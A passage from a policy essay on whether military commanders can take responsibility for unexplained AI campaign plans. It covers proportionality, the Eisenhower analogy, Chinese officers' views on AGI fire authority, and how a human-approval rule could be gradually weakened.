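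The Cove suggests that the lawyer ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows the target is lawful, and that a second officer approve the most dangerous strikes. A campaign planner has more than ninety seconds, but the extra time may not help if no one can understand the machine's reasoning. Hill and Blair expect this will often be true of the most creative plans.

Commanders already take responsibility for decisions based on advice they can't check. In June 1944, Dwight Eisenhower postponed the Normandy landings by a day because of a weather forecast he could not have produced himself. He also wrote a note taking all the blame in case the landings failed. But Eisenhower understood how the forecast affected the plan, whereas a commander who accepts an unexplained campaign plan may not know what any part of it is meant to achieve.

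The rule of proportionality makes this a legal problem. Suppose the machine recommends destroying a power station inland from Maren, which would probably kill 40 civilians. The commander has to compare those deaths with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated," and cannot do so without knowing how the strike would help. The machine might report that the strike would raise the chance of victory from 61% to 65%. The commander could weigh that figure, but it is only as reliable as the simulation that produced it, and on its own it probably does not describe a concrete and direct advantage.

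An unexplained recommendation to land at the smaller harbor on day six is different, because the landing need not harm civilians. The commander could ask how many soldiers would die if the landing failed, whether the force could withdraw, and what the government would lose. A commander who knew the answers could reasonably take responsibility without understanding why the machine recommended day six. An army could therefore accept an unexplained maneuver and still refuse an unexplained strike, because how much explanation a commander needs depends on whom each part of the plan may harm.

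### Would a state keep the rule if it expected to lose by it?

Rong and Hu (2025), two Chinese officers at the college that built the virtual commander, insist that AI must remain under human control. But their January 2025 *PLA Daily* article, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, also describes a dilemma. Denying an artificial general intelligence (AGI) system the authority to fire would greatly weaken its deterrent effect, while granting it would give machines control over human lives, and Rong and Hu leave open which to choose.

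States have sometimes kept a prohibition while losing. Germany had nerve gas in the Second World War but did not use it on the battlefield even as it collapsed, partly because its leaders feared retaliation. But Britain prepared in 1940 to use mustard gas on German troops if they landed on its beaches. Fear of retaliation would do less to protect a rule against machine command, because the enemy's obvious response is to adopt machine command too. Enemies would also find it hard to detect a violation, because the satellites that photograph missiles cannot show whether a human or a machine wrote a plan.

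How much the rule lowers the army's chance of winning depends on how often generals reject the machine's plan. Suppose the machine's plans would win 70% of campaigns like Maren and the generals' own plans 60%, and that generals are no better than chance at spotting the machine's bad plans. If they substitute their own plan one time in ten, the army wins 69% of its campaigns. If they do so half the time, it wins 65%. A government might accept a loss of one percentage point in return for clear responsibility. A general may also be right to reject a plan in order to spare a city, even if that makes victory less likely.

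Waiting for human approval is also less of a disadvantage at the operational level than in drone combat, so states have less reason to stop requiring it for operational decisions. If generals approve every plan the machine proposes, requiring their approval doesn't make victory less likely, but the machine is then making the decisions.

A state under pressure is therefore more likely to weaken the rule than to repeal it. It could still require a general's signature on every order but allow less and less time to read each one. The American wording would permit this because it requires "appropriate" human judgment without clearly defining the term. The White House has also ordered the Pentagon to review Directive 3000.09 every year as AI advances, which gives officials a yearly chance to decide that less human judgment is enough.
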